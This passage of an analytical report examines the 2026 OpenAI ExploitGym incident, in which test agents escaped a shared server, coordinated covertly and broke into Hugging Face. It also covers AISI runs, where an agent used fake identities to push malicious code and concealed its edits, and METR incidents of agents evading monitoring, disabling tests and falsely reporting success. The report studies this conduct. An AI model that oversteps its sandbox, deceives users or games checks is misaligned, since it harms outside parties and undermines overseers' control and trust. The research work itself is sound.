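Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, said in an interview that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. She also objected to headlines about machines going rogue. In her view, OpenAI benefits when people attribute autonomy or intent to its models because that relieves the company of responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable. Khlaaf is making the accountability claim as well as a claim about what caused the attack.

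Newport attributes the attack to how OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test. Programmers normally watch their AI agents and correct odd plans, but ExploitGym requires agents to work without human help. He argues that a company running such a test therefore has to restrict its agents with special care, and that OpenAI stopped doing so because it wanted to catch up with Anthropic, whose Mythos model had earned a reputation in cybersecurity.

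Newport was relying on a Financial Times article. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* reproduces the start of it. The Financial Times had spoken to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. Some said that OpenAI had been using "increasingly aggressive training methods" and had been warned that its approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Staff in testing and security were not surprised when it happened. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had endorsed a description of the company's latest model as a rottweiler that grabs a problem by the throat and does not let go until it is done.

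*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a more specific charge, which the New York Times published on 29 September. Months before the attack, two employees told top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The newspaper had seen the messages, which makes this better evidence than recollections alone, but the employees are unnamed.

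*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a later article in The Indian Express, reports that employees worried outsiders could easily steal the company's secrets. Their complaints therefore do not add to the evidence about unsafe testing, but the article does describe the same commercial pressure. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

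OpenAI's own chronology supports the charge of carelessness, without any need for anonymous sources. In May, agents in training were leaving one another messages on the shared server. By 26 May they had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued until the agents' heavy use made the server fail on 4 July.

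Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* quotes OpenAI as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is negligent deployment on almost any reading. The harm was foreseeable because agents had already done much of the same thing on a smaller scale, so premise 1 holds in its modest form.

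### Would ordinary care have prevented it?

Khlaaf's claim about prevention is stronger than the claim that OpenAI was at fault. Several ordinary measures probably would have worked. The sandboxes shared a server, so they were not fully isolated, and Wijk and colleagues point out that the makers of the server's software had not designed it to stop users communicating. OpenAI could also have stopped the run on 27 June and kept it off until someone understood the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had used such monitoring before the attack, but mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff.

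The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into infrastructure that was not part of its ExploitGym task. The software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial coding product encourage the model to stay within bounds. With them, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with the plainer instructions used in research. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it reassures customers. The company did not say which model it had tested, and it told the outside investigators that even its own researchers no longer had access to the main model in the attack.

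Fortune's early coverage (2026) stressed that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards on purpose. But measuring the most a model can do requires this, because testers can't see how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. Turning off the safeguards was defensible if the sandbox could contain the agents without them, but after June, OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could.

The events of early July make it harder to say that ordinary care would have been enough. After the server failed, OpenAI did roughly what a careful company does with faulty equipment. It took the server offline, replaced it with a fresh copy, withdrew the login the agents had shared, closed the weak points they had used, and reported the flaw to the supplier. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) that night, an agent reached a public website, and by the following afternoon agents had started a new message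 board. They had found a different, previously unknown flaw in the server.

The repair closed the hole in the server but left in place a model that would look for another. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. It has since concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Staff who thought of the June events as a server fault had a reason to resume the tests once the server was fixed, but they would have had a reason to keep the tests off if they had thought of the events as the work of a system that seeks ways around restrictions.

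Khlaaf could answer, correctly, that a properly sealed environment contains any program, whatever its tendencies. The but-for test supports her, since the attack would probably not have happened without the shared server. But it would probably not have happened with a model that accepted failure on an impossible task either, so this is a case of joint causation, like the care homes. Engineers also decide how strong to make a sandbox by considering what the program inside might try. The claim that "ordinary care would have prevented it" holds if ordinary care includes preparing for agents that work around their instructions, but is doubtful if it means treating them like any other software.

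### Did the agents follow instructions?

According to some early accounts, the agents had only done what OpenAI told them to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Fortune that the models had stuck to their assignment and just found an aggressive, unintended way to complete it. A week later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking and was "just completing a task". Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported that the test instructions had included "advanced exploitation" and "complex attack paths". Marcus wrote in passing that so-called rogue agents do what people program them to do.

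The investigation contradicts the plain version of this claim. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told each agent to use only a specific weakness in its target program, and warned that it would fail if it tried anything else. Breaking into another company was therefore outside the instructions, even if they did not mention Hugging Face. Scott Alexander had assumed in a July post on Astral Codex Ten that the prompt did not ban hacking other AI companies. On this point, the evidence for misalignment was stronger than he had supposed.

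Ó hÉigeartaigh's version is more careful because it separates the aim from the means. The agents kept trying to pass the test, but using means that the instructions exclude is still misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

A better defence is that the agents followed instructions from one another. They received requests and assignments on the message board, and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators had no mandate to pursue this idea, but they had an AI system classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In 25 cases, the reasons included an assignment or division of labour among agents, so obedience to other agents can explain part of the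 attack, but probably not most of it.

There is strong evidence that some of the agents knew they were doing something wrong, but only thin evidence that the whole group did. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task.

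These findings come from an AI system's analysis of between 10 and 30 transcripts. The investigators drew these at random from an early set of about 285, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for other kinds of behaviour, but not for this one, so they don't know how many of the 700 attackers recognised that they were out of bounds.

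If a share *p* of the agents thought the attack was permitted, the chance that a random sample of *n* agents includes none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 10 percent with 30 transcripts, or about 26 percent with 10 transcripts. Seeing no such agent in a sample of this size is therefore compatible with dozens of them among the 700, or even well over a hundred. This calculation also assumes that the system that read the transcripts made no mistakes.

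What agents write is also an unreliable guide to why they act, as the reruns of the blackmail scenario showed. In rare cases, though, their behaviour changed along with their words. One agent asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea. A third judged that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. A fourth held back from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. An agent that observes a limit in this way must have some working representation of it. But concern about ethics seldom stopped an agent for long.

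None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

### Passing the test as a goal

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. He conceded that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had removed the usual restrictions, and that it may have built the sandbox badly. He thought the description still applied, because the AI in the paperclip thought experiment was also doing what someone had asked. Casey Newton, who traced the break-in to training, largely agrees with him. Cotra and her fellow investigators also treat the attack as a misalignment incident, though their assignment did not include finding out how training had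 produced the behaviour.

The transcripts come close to the behavioural test for a machine goal, though nobody designed them for it. The agents kept changing their methods when they met obstacles. They calculated a flag when they could not get it directly, and worked on the scorer when they thought it would reject the flag. The agent that organised much of this work also gave out some assignments in the attack on Hugging Face. It seemed to lose interest once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test, although it may have stopped running at about that time. The repair of the server in early July was another obstacle, and new agents running largely on the same model got past it within hours.

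The difficulty of the tasks gives firmer evidence. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22 percent that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Both patterns suggest that the agents kept trying to pass after the intended method had failed. They also support the human-fault reading, since OpenAI set the unsolved tasks and chose how long the agents could work on them.

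Early accounts, including Newport's, said the agents were after the answers, and OpenAI still mainly describes the attack that way. The investigators think this gets the motive largely wrong. They analyzed 100 agents and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60. Many of these agents could already work out the right answer. A goal of passing the test, unlike a habit of looking up answers, explains why they went on to attack a company for information about a judge that did not exist.

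Other behaviour fits Alexander's account less well. He had expected each system to try to succeed at its own task, but many agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the results. One agent with a large allowance of work left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own score and so would have had little to lose, but agents also regularly shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. A trained habit of cooperation, or a goal that the agents shared, explains this better than a separate drive in each agent to pass its own test.

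The same evidence bears on questions Alexander raised in July. He asked whether the AI would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest route. In the one clear case the investigators describe, another agent objected and the plan stopped. He also asked whether such a system would resist being switched off. Nobody tested this, but agents knowingly risked ending their own runs, which gives little support to the idea that they valued survival for its own sake. After Hugging Face cut off access, some of the agents still running wrote that they would wait.

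The disposition most likely came from training, where OpenAI found signs of it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing its code. It found a way to reach the hidden program, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed systems beyond their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious forms became much more common. Part of the training took place while the first message board was in use.

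This is the kind of link between rewards and later behaviour that Alexander's account predicts. It is weaker evidence than the reward-hacking experiment by Jose and Stastny, because OpenAI had no comparison model. OpenAI also designed its searches after it knew what had happened, and no outside researcher has checked them. OpenAI helped to cause the behaviour by rewarding it, but, as with the care-home agent, the model's disposition is still part of the explanation. The restart of 7 July is hard to explain without it. Premise 2, that the harms can be explained without machine goals in the behavioural sense, is at best doubtful for this incident.

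OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" that depended on a rare combination of events. On 19 July, however, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the shared server. Agents also gained control of other parts of OpenAI's internal systems. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers later found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents, some of them about cheating on tests, on a message board the agents had started in May on an obscure German wiki. Unauthorised cooperation between OpenAI's agents was therefore not a rare accident, though the particular route into Hugging Face may have been.

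Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the attack was "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely". But one company's failure can't establish that, and OpenAI had methods it had not applied to this kind of work, such as monitoring its agents' reasoning. His remark applies better to the training problem than to the sandbox, because OpenAI says it works constantly against reward hacking and still misses some cases.

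Alexander borrowed Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. He classed the Hugging Face attack as misbehavior.

### How far to trust the investigation

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only a narrow period, and nearly all of their data covered 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the company's safeguards were adequate, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of the training and of that takeover.

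OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account. It also limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. They say that, apart from the places they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

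Missing records seem to be a smaller problem. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the action that sent each one. They found it for 93 and identified the likely sender for six of the other seven. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also driven about 5 percent of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

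They feared that these faults would make the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was and their teamwork more impressive. If so, the finding that agents recognised the attack as out of scope is more reliable than it might seem, because it goes against the system's bias. The accounts of elaborate cooperation and the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans deserve more caution, because the bias would favour both.

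The most useful check would be to give the research model the same tasks again with a real scorer, a way to report that a task is impossible, or a firmer ban on leaving the sandbox. The investigators could not do this because they could not run the model themselves.

### Breaches during tests at Anthropic and Meta

In the days after the attack became public, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had reached outside networks during internal tests. CBS News describes these incidents as apparently smaller and says Anthropic asked METR to help it understand what had gone wrong. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's cases dated back to April and happened in tests that people had misconfigured.

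Misconfiguration can explain more than it did at OpenAI. Suppose a company tells a model to attack every machine on a practice network, and by mistake connects that network to the internet. The model could then break into a real business while following its instructions exactly. The human error would explain the harm without any tendency in the model to work around restrictions. That explanation might be incomplete if transcripts showed that the model had noticed its targets were real and carried on.

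Two earlier episodes with Anthropic's Mythos model show why such records matter. Business Standard reports that a researcher had challenged an early version to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then took further steps that Anthropic found concerning. According to a passage that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, it posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked.

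In the other episode, Mythos came across the answers to a test on a misconfigured machine. Anthropic was using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words, and Alexander reads the tool's output as showing the model planning how to hide what it had found. That output is an interpretation, so it is weaker evidence than an action. If it is accurate, the misconfiguration explains how the model found the answers but not why it planned to hide this.

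## What past harms can show about later systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a real company, so both sides can cite the attack as a documented harm. Under premise 3, only documented harms could support concern about misalignment, and only if machine goals were needed to explain them. But critics usually rest the argument on the whole record rather than one incident. In that record, scams, biased software and careless releases far outnumber anything that looks like a machine pursuing its own goals. Several organisations keep records of AI harms, and their figures allow a rough check of this claim.

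### What the incident collections contain

The best known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors review them. RockCyber's *AI incident and benchmark trends* cites the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, for a count of 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

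One of the database's several sets of labels comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers have described. Simon Mylius, who researches AI incidents, generated these labels automatically for 988 incidents.

| Field | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
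| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | After deployment | 958 | 97% |
| | Before deployment | 22 | 2% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |

The top row is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it seems. The definition of the label "AI" covers harm that arises from something the system itself decided or did, such as generating harmful content. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer would qualify, and so would the face-recognition software that picked out Robert Williams, though neither needs a goal. The label "human" covers poor training data, malicious design and improper use, any of which could also have contributed to an incident labelled "AI". The coder has to pick the main cause as the source presents it, so the label partly depends on which cause a journalist stressed.

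The intent field doesn't specify whose intention it was. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents have AI as their main cause, even if all 281 "human" incidents and all 8 "other" ones were intentional. This doesn't show that the machines intended harm, because the intention could have been a person's. One of the examples in the definition is a system that people deliberately programmed to deceive.

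The repository has a category for what premise 2 denies, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It belongs to a group on system safety and failures, where 253 of the 261 incidents are classed as "lack of capability or robustness". The other 8, or 0.8 percent of all incidents, are spread across machine goals and three other categories. These counts support the track-record claim much better than the field for main cause does. However, each incident seems to get only one category, and an agent that deletes a table against its instructions could plausibly be classed under either machine goals or lack of capability.

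A newer version of the labelling covers 1,600 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language-model system run by the company Arcola AI reads the database's reports and labels each incident by risk, cause and severity. According to the initiative's *Incident Overview*, the system labelled about half of the incidents intentional and 2 percent as happening before deployment. Malicious actors are the largest group, and most of their incidents are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. In an earlier edition of the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35 percent of all incidents and 57 percent of those from 2025.

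The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents the tracker attributes to people rather than AI has also risen every year since 2021, while the share attributed to lack of capability has fallen. Programs that generate images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents and probably explain much of this trend, which critics could cite. A fraudster with a better voice cloner adds to the human share, but his success isn't evidence about what agents do.

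There is reason for some caution about the labels. The initiative reports on one page that its system agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article is still to come. It says on another page that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a far larger collection of about 19,500 entries on its site. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor's software draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. The total includes hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm, so it is not a count of harms. One entry is headed "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI".

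Rising totals may also reflect rising interest in AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, found that the number of reported incidents was going up while their share of all AI-related events stayed stable. The monitor is less useful for identifying causes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Themes like these describe the subject of a story rather than the cause of the harm.

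### What reporters do not see

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the AI Incident Database valuable, but they point out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that its incidents come from news reports, which are a selective and biased source. They are themselves skeptical of catastrophic misalignment, but their point weakens a record that skeptics often cite.

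Selective reporting hides evidence that would help each side. Reporters rarely learn what an agent did inside a company. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in May 2026, but the public learned of it only after the agents had attacked somebody else. Two percent of incidents are labelled as happening before deployment, which probably reflects what companies disclose more than what happens in their tests. Ordinary negligence is also easy to miss, because a family that loses its benefits may never find out that a program flagged the claim. Celebrity deepfakes and rogue agents, by contrast, both make good headlines. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so nobody can correct the totals for them.

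News reports also seldom establish causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares AI with aviation, where specialist teams investigate incidents at length and the US National Transportation Safety Board publishes the results. Little like this exists for AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI described a need to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes, but that the EU had not yet explained how.

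Some coders who classify AI incidents have tried to record more than journalists do. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a detailed scheme from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, which coders had applied to 214 incidents. Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, concentrates on technical causes. Its "goals" are the tasks that people built a system to do, such as recognising faces, so coders using it would not record a machine goal that nobody wanted.

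In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search open sources for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They think the risk could be catastrophic, but they share some of the motive for premise 3. They write that laboratory tests show behaviour that may not occur in real settings, so real cases are needed as well.

### The four invented cases under three rules

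Even with perfect reporting, the totals would depend on the coding rule, and the four invented cases from the start of this report show how much. A fraudster clones a woman's voice, a benefits agency wrongly stops payments to thousands of households, a companion chatbot draws a lonely teenager away from his friends, and an agent deletes a table that its user had told it to keep.

| Case | Who intended harm? | Who could have prevented it? | Did the system break its instructions? |
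|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | The fraudster | The fraudster | No |
| Benefits program | Nobody | The agency | No |
| Companion chatbot | Nobody | The firm | No |
| Deleted table | Nobody | The programmer and the vendor | Yes |
| Total | A person in 1 of 4 | People in 4 of 4 | The system in 1 of 4 |

Under the rule about prevention, people are responsible for all four harms, as they would be for almost any incident. The rule can't test premise 2, because people would still be responsible if the system had a goal.

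The rule about instructions comes closer to testing premise 2, but it can err in both directions. It counts the deleted table even if the agent only made a mistake. It also leaves out the chatbot, which would be misaligned if the firm wanted good conversation and got flattery.

Totals also depend on which incidents are collected. Suppose the collection has 50 incidents involving cloned voices, 30 involving benefits programs, 15 involving chatbots and 5 in which an agent deleted tables against instructions. The share of incidents in which a system broke its instructions is now 5 percent instead of 25, even though agents follow instructions as often as before. To judge how agents behave, we need to know how often they break instructions out of all the times they could have.

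### Evidence from private use and tests

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and reports severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2 percent. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Two percent is about 170 sessions, few of which would have made the news. These rates may well differ for other models and other kinds of work.

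METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has collected 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It gathered them for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), a study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 18 from METR's own tests of the models' abilities, 24 from public documents and 2 that companies shared anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use.

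METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) scores each of the 44 incidents for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers steps to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user. Of the incidents, 25 involved both, and in 5 the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

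The 44 incidents can't show how often such incidents happen. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, and METR picked them because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Anthropic may account for a large share only because it publishes more. Companies could redact what they had shared or leave the project without saying so, and METR admits that companies may not have reported, or even noticed, much worse incidents. However, METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so one of the usual objections to laboratory evidence doesn't apply.

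The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an incident in July 2026, when AISI was comparing two practice networks for measuring how well models hack. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, with internet access on and the developers' filters against dangerous hacking off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

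In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used. AISI discovered all this on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and it shut down every run within an hour.

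Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. As in the earlier experiments, the choice of model seems to have mattered. But some of these runs influenced others, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

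AISI does not put all the blame on the models. In some runs it had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to keep their activity off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, because it thought models with alignment training did not need these instructions. It also says it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents did not break out of a sandbox. But the faulty prompts do not fully explain the misbehavior, because in some runs an agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

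AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, so a strict reading of premise 3 excludes the whole episode from the evidence. This is a weakness in the premise, because the same behaviour might have counted if the maintainer had been tired and approved the code, and the maintainer's alertness has no bearing on what the model tends to do. A critic can fix this by counting near misses, as air accident investigators do, while still excluding invented scenarios like the blackmail test. But the critic would then have to count AISI's runs and many of METR's incidents, and could no longer say that there is no evidence on the other side to explain.

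### Is catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more careful reason to discount the danger. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They define a risk as speculative if we don't know whether its true probability is zero, and more observation or research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, by contrast, most of the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, so more observation now can't remove it.

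Narayanan and Kapoor group misalignment with the asteroid because the usual story relies on assumptions that may be false. In the paperclip thought experiment, a machine follows its orders so literally that it causes a disaster. They reply that no organisation would give such a machine power, because it would first have to perform well on less critical work. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system could also pass the early tests by deception. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage because they can examine the system's internals.

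They also reject numerical estimates of the risk. An insurer can price a car policy because many similar accidents have happened, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model, so forecasters offer personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

The events of 2026 give this argument mixed support. OpenAI's and AISI's agents misbehaved in tests, and both organisations stopped the runs and changed their methods, as the owners of the paperclip robot would. But OpenAI had seen serious warning signs in June and resumed testing in July, and most of METR's 24 public incidents seem to have come from systems already in use. Organisations apparently give agents consequential access before the agents have proved reliable.

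In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that this distinction between AI catastrophe and nuclear war is incoherent, because forecasters have no objective probability for either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are at or below 16 percent and a quarter are at or above 40 percent. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with perfect foresight would put each risk at 0 or 100 percent. The group admits that the AI risk is harder to judge, but only by degree.

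The AI Futures Project's other objection is that speculative risks shouldn't be ignored even if they form a coherent category. It cites a column that the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020 about two responses to COVID-19. Some people extrapolated the virus's growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others, whom Cowen called base-raters, distrusted such models and expected the world to stay roughly as it was. The base-raters were right that predicting a pandemic depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as well abroad as in China, but the AI Futures Project says they mistakenly treated great uncertainty as safety. It acknowledges that one could instead pick a scare that came to nothing, like the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people make decisions under uncertainty with the best tools they have.

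The second objection seems sound, and the asteroid example supports it. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though its true risk might have been zero. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance of disaster is then 2 percent, and someone who must act today should take it as seriously as any other 2 percent risk. But research might soon reduce this figure to zero or raise it to 10 percent, which makes research unusually valuable.

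It is less clear whether the objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is interpreting their position, since they never explicitly recommend ignoring such risks, and they do want more research on these risks. They also can't accept premise 3 in its strict form, because if observation and research can show whether the risk is zero, then evidence other than past harm must count.

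### How much should a clean record change a belief?

Both sides can agree that past incidents are some evidence and still disagree about how much. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that capable agents will develop dangerous goals. Call this hypothesis *H*. She then learns that the record contains no harm that requires a machine goal to explain it. Suppose such a clean record was certain if *H* is false, and had probability *L* if *H* is true. By Bayes' rule, the chance of *H* is now

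0.3*L* / (0.3*L* + 0.7).

If past systems were mostly too weak to pursue a goal despite obstacles, they would have left a clean record no matter what later systems will do. *L* is then high, say 90 percent. The formula gives 0.27/0.97, so her belief falls only from 30 percent to about 28 percent.

Suppose instead that companies had already tested and used capable agents widely, so that a dangerous goal would have had many chances to become apparent. A clean record would then be surprising if *H* were true. With *L* at 10 percent, the formula gives 0.03/0.73, and her belief in *H* falls to about 4 percent.

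The two answers use the same starting belief, record and formula. They differ only in *L*, so any argument for one over the other has to be about *L*. The absence of such harms so far is not by itself a reason to choose 4 percent over 28 percent.

Suppose that if *H* is true, each deployment of a capable agent has a probability *q* of producing a public harm that investigators trace to a machine goal. After *n* independent deployments, *L*, the probability of a clean record if *H* is true, is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in 1,000, *L* is still 90 percent after about 105 deployments and falls to 10 percent after about 2,300. If investigators recognise only one such harm in five, *L* falls to 10 percent after about 11,500 deployments. These figures are rough because real deployments aren't independent, as thousands of them may use the same model.

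Only capable agents count towards *n*. The thousands of incidents in the collections add very little, because most involved software that scored, recognised or generated something and could not have carried out a plan. The early language models also add little, because they could not execute complex tasks. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that goals come with the later training for agents. If he is right, we should expect no harms from machine goals in the early years, and *L* for that period is close to 1.

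Skeptics have a good answer for the later years. In its reply, the AI Futures Project cited the coding tool Cursor's claim of a million daily users to show how fast AI was spreading. With that much use, *n* is no longer small. The worriers can't describe AI as spreading faster than any earlier technology and also say that it has hardly had an opportunity to go wrong. They can still say that most Cursor sessions are short and give the agent little to gain by breaking a rule, which would make *q* tiny.

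The record is also no longer quite clean, since the Hugging Face attack is hard to explain without some sort of machine goal. The first calculation does not allow for this, because it treated a clean record as certain if *H* is false. But an agent might break rules to pass a test even if no agent ever acquires a dangerous goal. Suppose the attack was twice as likely if *H* is true as if it is false. The attack would then double the odds of *H* from 3:7 to 6:7, and raise a 30 percent belief in *H* to about 46 percent. A skeptic who thinks the attack was equally likely either way, given how OpenAI ran the test, should not change their estimate.

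### Could any record count against the worry?

Skeptics can object that the worriers always find a reason for a high *L*, saying that weak systems couldn't misbehave and that strong ones will hide their goals until they have enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the view that deceptive systems are a ticking time bomb. If *L* is 1, a clean record of any length leaves the 30 percent unchanged. Skeptics say that a theory is not being tested by evidence if no clean record can count against it.

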